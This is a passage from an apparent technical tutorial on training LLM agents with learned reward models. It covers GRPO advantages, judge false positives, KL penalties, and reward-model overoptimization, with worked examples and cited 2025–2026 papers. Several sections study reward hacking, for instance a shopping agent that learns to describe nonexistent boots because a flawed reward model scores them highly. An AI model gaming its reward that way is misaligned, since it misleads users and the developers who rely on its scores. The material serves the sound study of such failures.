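$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + s & \text{if the tests show that the issue is resolved,} \\ -0.5 + s & \text{if the attempt is unfinished,} \\ s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A resolved attempt receives a reward between 1 and 2. An unresolved one receives between 0 and 1, or between −0.5 and 0.5 if unfinished. Even if the learned score is 0 for a resolved attempt and 1 for an unresolved one, the two tie. The test results therefore determine the order between successes and failures, while the learned score sets the order among attempts with the same test result. When every attempt in a group fails the tests, the learned score provides all the signal.

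Even with this ordering, an update can go in the wrong direction. If one of eight attempts is resolved and receives a reward of 1.2, another is unresolved but gets 0.8, and the other six get 0.1 each, the average is 0.325. Because 0.8 is above that average, the update also makes the unresolved attempt more likely. That is useful if the attempt was a near miss but harmful if it only looked like one.

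*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) measured how often such reversals occur for a search agent whose reward combines the quality of its answer with a smaller bonus for finding useful documents. The bonus adds at most 0.25, so a completely right answer always scores higher than a completely wrong one. On saved trajectories, two versions of the bonus reversed the order of 0.57% and 1.49% of pairs whose answers differed in quality, and changed the direction of 1.02% and 2.49% of the updates. The researchers made these measurements before training with the bonus and used them to choose its size.

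Shum and colleagues trained a warmed-up 30-billion-parameter model with the combined reward and reached 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% with tests alone. With the learned score alone, the model improved faster at first but levelled off below the combined-reward result. They also trained with a "poorly calibrated" reward model that had comparable best-of-n results, then tested all four agents on other benchmarks.

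| Reward during training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and learned score | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Learned score only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated score only | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The combined reward's three-point lead on SWE-bench Verified is only 15 of 500 tasks, which would be weak evidence on its own. But the combined reward also came first on all four other benchmarks, so the advantage is probably real. The poor reward model had a much larger effect, a harmful one, but its name is misleading because calibration wasn't its only weakness. It also had a lower AUC and was trained on only 5,000 examples from one dataset, all produced by another model. The experiment shows that a weak reward model can pass a best-of-n test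 and still badly damage an agent, but it doesn't show that poor calibration was the cause.

### Accurate scores that teach slowly

A reward model can also order every pair correctly and still be a poor teacher. Razin and colleagues' 2025 paper builds on the earlier result that the gradient shrinks when a policy's rewards barely differ. It proves that the gradient can't quickly recover, which gives a lower limit on training time. For any chosen improvement in average reward, whether proxy or true, the time needed is at least proportional to

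$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and the variance is that of the reward model's scores on this policy's outputs. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the limit is ten times higher. Accuracy does not appear in the formula. Scores of 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503 order three attempts as correctly as 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 do, but they give the policy far less to learn from. Best-of-n sampling needs only the order, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always ideal for it.

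To test this, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to write answers with each of their five reward models and with a sixth that ranked every pair correctly but scored answers close together. The sixth had a variance of 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the others, and true reward rose much more slowly with it than with less accurate models. After one pass over the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy alone was negative, partly because the comparison included so few reward models and one was perfectly accurate by design.

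For the first few passes, training on some of the learned rewards worked better than training directly on the true reward, whose variance was only 0.256. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under a learned reward and could fall, so the learned reward's accuracy matters more in longer runs.

The variance of the scores depends on the policy as well as on the reward model. For example, suppose a reward model gives high scores only to shopping agents that compare several shops. A policy that does this in a fifth of its attempts gets widely spread scores, while one that never does gets nearly the same low score every time. Razin and colleagues tried four public reward models on several starting policies and found that the best one depended on the policy. The reward model with the widest spread raised the proxy reward most for every policy, but its scores were too inaccurate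 for the true reward to rise with it.

Two later papers qualify this result. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) notes that a wider spread of scores acts like a higher learning rate when the algorithm doesn't divide by their standard deviation. Razin and colleagues used such an algorithm in their main experiments, so a higher learning rate or that division might remove part of the slowness.

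*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that spread in reward scores helps only when it separates better outputs from worse ones. One example prompt asks for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, which has several right answers because there were several events. A popular reward model gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, though both had won. It gave Jack Sock, who had not won, −18.8, which is higher than Farah's score. A policy trained on these scores would learn to prefer some right answers to others, and sometimes a wrong answer to a right one. The paper defines *specificity* as the probability that two equally good outputs get the same score, within a small tolerance. On a benchmark of questions with several right answers, the same reward model separated good answers from bad ones 99% of the time, but its specificity was 42%.

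SWE-RM's combined reward is designed to give different scores to attempts that all pass the tests. This can help because the tests are imperfect and some passing patches are better than others. There is less reason to add a learned score to successful attempts when a task's tests are dependable.

### Tests to pass before training

A developer can run the following tests on one set of saved attempts by the warmed-up policy, such as eight attempts at each of 100 practice tasks. The attempts need success labels from people or trusted checks. *AgentOmnia* sets a minimum for each of its own five measures, so that a high score on one can't compensate for a failure on another.

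1. Measure the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected separately, then repeat this for the hard tasks alone. With 200 labelled failures, a measured rejection rate of 64% has a margin of error of about seven points.
2. For each task with both outcomes, check how often a success scores higher than a failure. If the reward model applies a list of criteria, assess the difficult ones separately, since *AgentOmnia* found that easy criteria such as correct format can hide errors on complex procedures.
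3. Subtract the group average from the learned scores and from the true outcomes, and count how often the two results have opposite signs. Each of these cases is an update in the wrong direction.
4. Compare the spread of scores between successes and failures with the spread among successes. If the second is as large as the first, the policy will spend much of its training on differences that don't matter.
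5. If the score has to clear a pass mark or is added to another reward, compare its Brier score with that of always guessing the success rate.
6. Score the same trajectories several times. Differences between repeats should be small compared with the gap between successes and failures. *Thomson* (2026), a report on models for legal and other professional work, screens its judges for a consistent signal as well as for agreement with experts, because a judge can be consistently wrong.
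7. Confirm that the longest trajectories fit into the reward model's input, with room to spare in case attempts get longer during training.

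## Running reinforcement learning from the warmed-up agent

Reinforcement learning runs in a loop. The agent attempts a batch of tasks, the reward model scores the attempts, an algorithm uses the scores to update the agent, and the updated agent attempts the next batch. Errors in the scores can build up because each batch comes from a policy that earlier errors helped shape. How much these errors change the policy depends on the algorithm's settings and on the warmed-up model that training starts from.

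### One iteration on live websites

Yang and colleagues train their web agent in 80 to 100 browsers at once. Each browser runs in its own container, so a crash or a stale cookie can't affect other attempts. The agent attempts each task five times, with enough randomness in its sampling for the attempts to differ.

Scoring starts with rules, which save calls to the judge. An attempt gets −1 if repeated format errors ended it, and 0 if it ran out of steps or gave no final answer. The judge scores only completed attempts, giving each a 1 or a 0. It receives the task, the answer, three recent screenshots, and a list of the agent's actions with the browser's messages about them. If the judge times out or the infrastructure fails, the team can leave the attempt out of the update.

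Each iteration collects groups of five attempts until 48 groups have rewards that are not all the same, then trains on those 240 attempts. When the team instead collected a fixed number of groups, the number of useful ones varied between iterations, and the training reward and evaluation results became less stable.

Training ran for 90 iterations with a limit of 15 steps per attempt, then for 50 more with a limit of 30. The team compared this schedule with fixed limits.

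| Step limit during training | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70.6 | 60.7 | 57.3 |
| 15 | 70.1 | 65.0 | 63.3 |
| 30 | 66.7 | 65.4 | 63.3 |
| 15, then 30 | 74.1 | 67.0 | 64.0 |

A limit of 10 clearly hurts performance on the two benchmarks with longer tasks. The advantage of the two-phase schedule is less certain. On DeepShop it is one task in 150, and some of the gain could come from longer training if the fixed-limit runs stopped after 90 iterations.

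The agent's input at each step matters more than the step limit. The input includes the current screenshot but no earlier ones, along with all the agent's earlier reasoning and the browser's messages about earlier actions. In runs limited to 15 steps, removing the earlier reasoning cut the success rate on Online-Mind2Web from 65.0% to 41.3%, and removing the messages instead cut it to 57.0%. Adding a second screenshot gave a success rate of 65.3% but increased training compute from about 240 GPU hours to 400.

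### From scores to advantages

The algorithm here is a version of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares each attempt with the others at the same task. If the group's rewards have average $\bar R$ and standard deviation $s$, an attempt with reward $R$ has the *advantage*

$$A = \frac{R - \bar R}{s}.$$

A positive advantage makes the attempt more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. For pass-or-fail rewards, *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that the advantage's size depends only on the number of successes, $n^+$, and failures, $n^-$. Each success gets $\sqrt{n^-/n^+}$, and each failure gets $-\sqrt{n^+/n^-}$.

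In a group of eight with two successes, each success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Now suppose the reward model wrongly passes one of the failures.

| Advantage | Correct verdicts | One failure passed |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the two real successes | +1.73 | +1.29 |
| The failure in question | −0.58 | +1.29 |
| Each of the other five failures | −0.58 | −0.77 |

The false success now gets the same push as the real ones, which have each lost a quarter of theirs.

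The damage is worse on tasks that the policy can't yet do. If all eight attempts fail and the judge scores them correctly, the group has no effect. If the judge wrongly passes one, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, more than a real success got in the example above. A judge that accepts 5% of failures will pass at least one attempt in 34% of such groups. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, notes more generally that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

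Random errors mostly slow learning down. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the average difference in advantage between a real success and a real failure as

$$\frac{1 - \delta_{\text{FN}} - \delta_{\text{FP}}}{\sigma},$$

where $\delta_{\text{FN}}$ is the share of successes the judge rejects, $\delta_{\text{FP}}$ is the share of failures it accepts, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its verdicts. Hu and Chong's trained judge for coding agents rejected 15% of successes and accepted 36% of failures. For a policy that succeeds a quarter of the time, the difference would be 0.98 with this judge and 2.31 with a perfect one. The policy would still learn in the right direction, at less than half the strength. This assumes that the judge's errors are random and don't favour one kind of failure.

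As with SWE-RM's combined reward, a failure can get a positive advantage by scoring above its group's average. If a group of five web attempts contains one with repeated format errors (−1) and four ordinary failures (0), the ordinary failures each get +0.5 and the attempt with format errors gets −2. This trains the agent to follow the format, as intended, but it also reinforces whatever else the four ordinary failures did. *CoRPO* (2025) points out that such cases are common early in training and on hard tasks.

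### From advantages to updates

Every token the agent writes during an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, so training makes a pointless detour more likely if the attempt succeeded and a sensible first click less likely if it failed. The method relies on many attempts to average out these mistakes. *Clearing the FoG* assigns part of its reward more precisely, by giving the reward for finding evidence only to the turn that found it.

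Yang and colleagues also chose not to divide an attempt's contribution by its number of turns. That division is common in multi-turn GRPO, but it would weaken the signal from hard tasks, which need more steps.

For each token, the update maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 0.8,\, 1.28)\,A\big), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(\text{token})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{token})},$$

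where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that produced the attempt. If the advantage is positive, the token stops contributing once its probability has grown by 28%. If the advantage is negative, it stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. A token that started at 0.10 gets no further push above 0.128 or below 0.08. The more generous upper limit leaves room for unlikely tokens to grow. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025), which sets the upper limit even higher, at 40%, reports that this helps the policy keep its variety.

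Clipping matters most when the algorithm trains on the same attempts more than once. Live browsing is slow, so researchers may want to make several passes over each batch. Yang and colleagues compared one, two and three passes and found that two worked best. One pass led to slower learning and worse evaluation results. With three, the training reward stayed high, but the evaluation success rate peaked early and later declined.

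The team attributes the decline to stale data, because by the third pass the policy has moved away from the one that produced the attempts. Three passes may instead move the policy further per iteration, so it sooner reaches the point where more reward no longer means better work. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The decline would not have been visible from the training reward alone.

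Clipping does not prevent drift over a whole run, because each new batch resets the ratio to 1. A token whose probability grew by 28% in each of ten successive iterations would end up about twelve times as likely as it was at the start. Limiting the total drift requires comparing the agent with a fixed reference.

### The KL-regularised objective

The usual fixed point is the reference policy, through the KL penalty. For a given task, the policy maximises

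$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this objective to optimal control research in the 2000s, which language-model researchers took up from 2019. With $\beta = 0$, the objective is just the expected reward and does not depend on the reference policy.

The objective has an exact solution. Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives it from a reweighted version of the reference policy,

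$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this definition for $r(y)$ and substituting the result into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled.

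Suppose a warmed-up shopping agent, given the boots request, gives up 70% of the time, finds suitable boots 29% of the time, and confidently describes boots that don't exist 1% of the time. A reward model scores these responses 0, 1 and 5 respectively, and the 5 is a mistake.

| Response | Reference | Score | Solution at β = 1 | Solution at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up | 70% | 0 | 23.5% | 53.8% |
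| Finds suitable boots | 29% | 1 | 26.5% | 36.8% |
| Invents boots | 1% | 5 | 49.9% | 9.4% |

At $\beta = 1$, the agent makes the error in half of its responses, although the warmed-up model almost never made it. Doubling $\beta$ reduces this to about 9%, but the stronger penalty also limits real improvement. If the reward model had correctly scored the invented boots 0, the agent would have found suitable boots 53% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and only 40% at $\beta = 2$. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the penalty as controlling how far a policy moves, but not in which direction.

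The warm-up can protect against the same error. If it had left the invented boots at 0.01% instead of 1%, their share at $\beta = 1$ would be about 1%. Each tenfold drop in a response's reference probability cancels $2.3\beta$ points of score. A response with a reference probability of exactly zero would stay at zero, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, but a language model's softmax gives every token at least a tiny probability.

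These figures describe the end point of unlimited training, which real runs don't reach. They also apply to raw scores, whereas GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight with two successes, this division makes the reward count 2.3 times as much against a separate KL penalty. The effective strength of the penalty therefore varies from task to task, even when $\beta$ is fixed.

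### Three roles for one model

The example shows why the choice of warm-up affects more than the agent's initial success rate. The warmed-up model has up to three roles in reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning starts from the warmed-up agent, which therefore determines which responses the agent tries. An agent that invents boots in 0.01% of attempts does so about once every 42 iterations, at 240 attempts per iteration. Even without a KL penalty, the reward model's mistake can't influence training until the agent makes that attempt.

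*Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes the standard arrangement, in which the fine-tuned model provides both the initial weights and the anchor. The anchor supplies the reference probabilities in the formula, and its stated purpose is to keep the policy's outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on.

That purpose depends on the warmed-up model's third role, as the source of the reward model's training data. If the warmed-up model invents boots in 1% of attempts, 10,000 labelled attempts will include about 100 examples, which may be enough for the reward model to learn that they are failures. At 0.01%, there will be about one. The reward model is therefore least reliable on responses that the warmed-up model rarely gives, which are also the ones the anchor discourages most strongly. The two protections complement each other only if the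 same model is both the anchor and the source of the training data.

Developers can easily break this link by accident. Suppose a team labels attempts from one checkpoint, trains a reward model on them, and then starts reinforcement learning from an earlier checkpoint because it has more room to improve. The reward model's training data no longer comes from the checkpoint used as the starting point and anchor. The team should at least repeat its tests of the reward model on attempts from the new checkpoint.

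Yang and colleagues use their warmed-up model only as the starting point and do not anchor the agent to it during reinforcement learning. Their main judge is a general-purpose model that they did not train. They trained their smaller judge on 12,500 varied attempts collected during online training. These attempts should cover more of what the agent does later in a run.

### Why online updates stay close to the start

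A policy can stay fairly close to its starting point even without a KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with a binary success reward and no such penalty. Its scores on older benchmarks stayed almost unchanged as it learned, while supervised fine-tuning to the same level on the new task made it lose much more of its earlier ability.

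To find the cause, they compared four training methods on the science questions. Two trained on the policy's own answers and two on fixed answers from elsewhere, and one method in each pair also learned from wrong answers. Training on the policy's own answers led to less drift for the same accuracy, whether or not the method learned from wrong answers, so the difference came from the source of the answers.

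To see why, suppose that on the boots request a policy fails half the time and succeeds by filtering (30%), searching for the exact product (15%) or browsing a brand's page (5%). If reinforcement learning removes the failures and keeps the relative frequencies of the successes the same, the policy uses these methods 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, the smallest possible for a policy that always succeeds. If the policy instead imitates a demonstrator who always browses the brand's page, it also succeeds every time, but the divergence is $\ln 20$, or 3.0 nats.

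Shenfeld and colleagues call this preference for nearby solutions "RL's Razor". They prove that, for a binary reward and under simplifying conditions on the set of possible policies, policy-gradient training converges to the policy closest to the starting policy in KL divergence among those that earn perfect reward. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) gives a related explanation that applies well to agents. Reinforcement learning adjusts behaviour only in situations the policy itself reaches, so a web agent gets no direct update for pages it never opens.

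With a learned reward, though, the nearest solution may be a wrong one. Suppose the shopping policy invents boots in 20% of all attempts and the judge accepts those answers. The nearest policy whose answers the judge always accepts then invents boots 29% of the time. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is 0.36 nats, compared with 0.69 for the policy that always succeeds. A small KL divergence is therefore evidence that the agent has kept its older skills, but much weaker evidence that it is doing the task properly.

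Training on the policy's own attempts doesn't guarantee improvement, either. One of the four methods imitated the policy's correct answers, and it worked about as well as GRPO on the science questions. Yang and colleagues tried nearly the same method on web tasks, and their agent got worse. The web tasks were longer, and the judge was less reliable than an answer key. Either difference could explain the failure.

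### What developers do with the anchor

Recent projects differ on whether to keep the KL penalty. Yang and colleagues omit it to keep the training signal focused on task success, and their ablations don't include a run with it. *DAPO* (2025), an open system for training reasoning models, drops it because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning will move far from its starting point anyway. DAPO also uses a rule-based reward, so it has less need to keep the policy's outputs within the range that a learned reward model can score accurately.

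*AGPO* (2026) compared three penalty coefficients on mathematics problems. Removing the penalty gave the best pass@1 on all five benchmarks, about a point higher than the largest coefficient did, but performance declined noticeably when training continued for hundreds of updates. AGPO learns mainly by making wrong answers less likely, which, according to the paper, makes it less dependent on the penalty than ordinary GRPO.

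*Scaling Up RL* argues that dropping the penalty suits base models that have had no supervised fine-tuning. Its run started from a model that could already reason coherently, and the penalty helped keep training stable and the outputs varied. This seems to favor keeping the penalty for a warmed-up agent too, but the run used verifiable rewards, and Yang and colleagues' warmed-up agent improved without a penalty.

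*GUI-Libra* (2026), which shares several authors with OpenWebRL, keeps the penalty when training an agent on recorded steps. Its reward compares each action with the demonstrated one, so a different but equally good click counts as an error. The penalty limits the effect of these ambiguous rewards. An older web-agent project, *AutoGLM* (2024), used a KL constraint because its policy drifted as the practice tasks changed from phase to phase.

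| Project | KL coefficient | Main source of reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 0 | Judge |
| *DAPO* | 0 | Rules |
| *AGPO* | 0 (also tried 0.0005 and 0.001) | Rules |
| *Scaling Up RL* | 0.0001 | Rules |
| *GUI-Libra* | 0.001 or 0.005 | Rules, from recorded steps |
| *Clearing the FoG* | 0.03 | Composite reward |

The coefficients are only roughly comparable, because the projects scale their rewards differently. They also have to estimate the divergence from sampled tokens, since summing over every possible output is impossible. *Scaling Up RL* and *Clearing the FoG* use an estimator known as $k_3$:

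$$k_3 = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - 1.$$

In the earlier example of drift, a policy that had chosen evenly between two actions came to choose one of them 90% of the time. The estimator gives 0.14 when the policy samples that action and 2.39 when it samples the other. The average, weighted by how often the policy samples each action, is 0.37 nats, which is the exact divergence. This calculation needs to exclude an agent's tool outputs, as *Clearing the FoG* does, because the policy didn't write them.

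A fixed reference policy can slow learning in a long run. In the NVIDIA run, the penalty for moving away from the reference policy came to dominate the objective, and the updates shrank. The team responded by replacing the reference policy with a recent copy of the current one and restarting the optimiser, especially when validation results fell or stopped improving. One such reset restored coding performance after a sharp decline.

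Each reset also lets the policy move further from the original reference. In the boots example, training to the solution at $\beta = 2$, resetting the reference and training again at the same $\beta$ would give exactly the solution at $\beta = 1$, where the agent invents boots half the time. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compared resets with a schedule that lowers $\beta$ to reach the same theoretical end point, using a learned reward for summaries. The schedule did better than a fixed $\beta$ but worse than resets. The paper's explanation is that a reset keeps the policy close to the good region it has just found.

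Even with a well-chosen reference, the KL penalty punishes a policy for doing what the reference rarely does, but hardly for abandoning what the reference often does, as *ARMOR* (2026) notes. If the reference uses ten methods equally often and the policy keeps only one, the penalty is just 2.3 nats, while the divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference to the policy, is infinite. That direction also predicted forgetting better in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, so it is worth logging both directions.

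### Does reinforcement learning undo the imitation?

Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*, prove that reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning raises the supervised loss. They assume that fine-tuning has matched the distribution of the demonstrations exactly and that reinforcement learning then reaches the reweighted solution above. The loss rises by

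$$C(\beta) = \ln Z - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[r(y)],$$

averaged over tasks, and this is never negative. With the reference policy and scores from the boots example, the increase is 0.75 nats at $\beta = 1$ and 0.09 at $\beta = 2$.

The result is correct but less surprising than it sounds, because a model that matches its demonstrations exactly has the lowest possible supervised loss, and any change to its outputs raises that loss. The increase $C(\beta)$ is the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one. Real warm-ups also stop far short of an exact match.

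The supervised loss measures how closely an agent imitates its demonstrator. An agent has to act differently from its demonstrator to do better, as Yang and colleagues' web agent did, so a higher loss doesn't mean a worse agent.

Niu and colleagues tested the theorem on a 0.6-billion-parameter model that judged whether sentences were grammatical, with a rule-based reward. The supervised loss jumped when reinforcement learning began and eventually exceeded the base model's. When they reversed the order, fine-tuning lowered accuracy from about 69% to 67%, slightly below the base model's. This is a reason to be careful about adding demonstrations after reinforcement learning, for instance to repair an agent's format, although a small classification task provides little evidence about agents.

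The paper concludes that developers should optimise the two stages jointly. The theorem doesn't establish this, since it compares losses and not final performance. In the mathematics experiments of Limozin and colleagues, running the stages separately outperformed most methods that mixed them.

### Is a more conservative start safer?

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that policies kept closer to the reference policy before online training exploited the reward model more. The opposite might be expected if reward models are most accurate near the reference policy. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO (direct preference optimisation), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. DPO has its own $\beta$, and a higher value keeps the policy closer to its reference. They trained one policy at each of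 three values, then trained each policy online on grade-school mathematics, with the average score of three small reward models as the reward.

To measure exploitation, they divided the proxy and true rewards by their starting values, subtracted the true reward from the proxy, and added up the difference over the periods when it was positive. The total was 31.1 for the least conservative start, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most conservative. They argue that conservative training lowers entropy, which makes answers less varied and leads the policy into regions where the reward models disagree and are easy to exploit.

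The evidence for this explanation is weak. The three starting policies had nearly equal entropy (0.81 to 0.82 nats), and the most conservative policy gained a little entropy during online training. Its answers were also slightly closer to the reward models' training data. The reward models' scores did differ more on its answers, but the difference from the middle setting was small (2.09 compared with 2.03).

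The theory doesn't support it either. The paper states that entropy falls as $\beta$ rises, but its appendix derives the opposite. That derivation also omits a term for the reference policy, and with the term included, entropy can rise or fall. In the boots example, it falls from 1.04 nats at $\beta = 1$ to 0.92 at $\beta = 2$.

The measure of exploitation has a more serious problem. The gap was negative for most of training, which by the paper's definition means that the true reward had grown more than the proxy, each relative to its starting value. In the least conservative run, the gap reached about −3 million, probably because the starting accuracy was zero and the formula divides by a constant of about one ten-millionth in its place. If so, the low total for that run may reflect this division more than resistance to exploitation.

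Three settings are also too few for a reliable trend, since their totals would fall in this order by chance one time in six even if $\beta$ had no effect. The same $\beta$ also scaled the penalty during online training, so the runs differed in both starting point and penalty strength.

Finally, the starting policies learned from preferences rather than demonstrations, and the reward models were trained on a general collection of rated answers, not on the policies' own outputs. The experiment therefore doesn't test the usual arrangement, in which the warmed-up model fills all three roles. The concern behind the experiment is still reasonable, since heavy imitation can leave a policy overconfident and harder to improve. A team could test whether heavy imitation also makes the policy more likely to exploit the reward model by starting from several checkpoints of one warm-up, keeping the online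 settings the same, and comparing true success rates at equal proxy reward.

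## Why optimising a learned reward eventually hurts

A reward model can be accurate on average and still push a policy towards bad outputs, because training favours the outputs with the highest scores. A very high score is more likely than an ordinary one to contain a large error. As training continues, the policy also produces outputs less and less like the reward model's training data, and the reward model's errors tend to be larger on those outputs.

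### Choosing the highest score

The table shows five attempts by a shopping agent at the boots request, with each attempt's true quality out of ten, the reward model's error and the resulting score.

| Attempt | True quality | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −2 | 6 |
| B | 7 | +2 | 9 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| D | 5 | +1 | 6 |
| E | 4 | −1 | 3 |

The errors add up to zero, so the average score equals the average true quality, which is 6. Attempt B wins with a score three points above average, but its true quality is only one point above average, and the other two points are error. Attempt A is the best of the five but loses because the reward model underrated it.

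Statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents, relates it to regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives its expected size. If true quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the highest-scoring of $N$ attempts overstates its quality by

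$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_N$$

on average. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that comes from true quality, and $\kappa_N$ is the expected largest of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The last factor grows slowly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that it never exceeds $\sqrt{2\ln N}$.

When true quality and the reward model's error vary equally, half of the top-scoring attempt's lead over the mean score is error, on average, however many attempts there are. Measured in standard deviations of true quality, the top-scoring of 4 attempts scores 1.46 above the mean but is only 0.73 better. With 1,000 attempts, it scores 4.58 above the mean and is 2.29 better, so the true gain and the overstatement both roughly triple.

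This kind of noise therefore explains why a policy falls short of its scores, but not why the policy would get worse. Some errors, such as a constant added to every score, don't even cause a shortfall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives this example and cites theoretical work on best-of-n sampling in which true reward can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then rise. The outcome depends on how the errors relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours.

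### Leaving the training data

A reward model's errors become more dangerous when they depend on how unusual an output is. If all the labelled attempts at shopping tasks compared between one and four shops, and each extra shop improved the result by one point, a reward model could learn that more shops are always better. But an agent that visits more than four shops starts to run out of steps before it can answer.

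| Shops compared | Score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 |

This reward model makes no errors on attempts like those in its training data, so testing it on held-out attempts from the same policy would not reveal the problem. Liu and colleagues make the general point in their survey of reinforcement learning from human feedback that average error on the training distribution matters less than error on the outputs that the optimised policy produces. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme case from outside language modelling, in which a model fits randomised historical data almost perfectly but recommends a treatment with no real benefit.

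Reinforcement learning reaches such regions more easily than best-of-n sampling. If the warmed-up agent compares more than four shops once in a thousand attempts, only about 6% of sets of 64 attempts will include a case of it. Reinforcement learning can make this behaviour more common with every update, until the agent does it on every task. *Embedded Agency* compares the two kinds of failure to interpolation and extrapolation. Failures of extrapolation are harder to anticipate, because behaviour can change sharply as optimisation gets stronger.

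### The gold-model experiment

Measuring this effect with human judges is expensive, because every stage of training produces new outputs to judge. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred, and then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those labels.

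The team then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning with PPO. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters and had already been through supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations. The team used gold scores only to measure the results. With both methods, the gold reward first rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept climbing.

Gao and colleagues described the curves in terms of $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. They set the gold reward to zero at the start and measured it in standard deviations. Best-of-n sampling follows

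$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d),$$

and reinforcement learning follows

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \ln d).$$

The coefficients come from fitting the curves and differ between the two methods. For best-of-n, the divergence can be calculated from $n$ alone, as $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. It is 3.2 nats for 64 attempts, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. The team chose the best-of-n law using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then ran the experiment up to 60,000, where the law still held.

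"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" interprets $\alpha$ as the effect of ordinary noise and $\beta$ as the effect of failure outside the training data. Independent, normally distributed noise could not have produced a decline, so the paper attributes the fall mainly to extrapolation. Larger proxy reward models had smaller values of $\beta$, as expected if they extrapolate better. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly depended on the proxy's size.

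### Reading the reinforcement-learning curve

For $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the reinforcement-learning law gives the following gains.

| Distance $d$ | KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.68 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |
| 16 | 256 | −1.74 |

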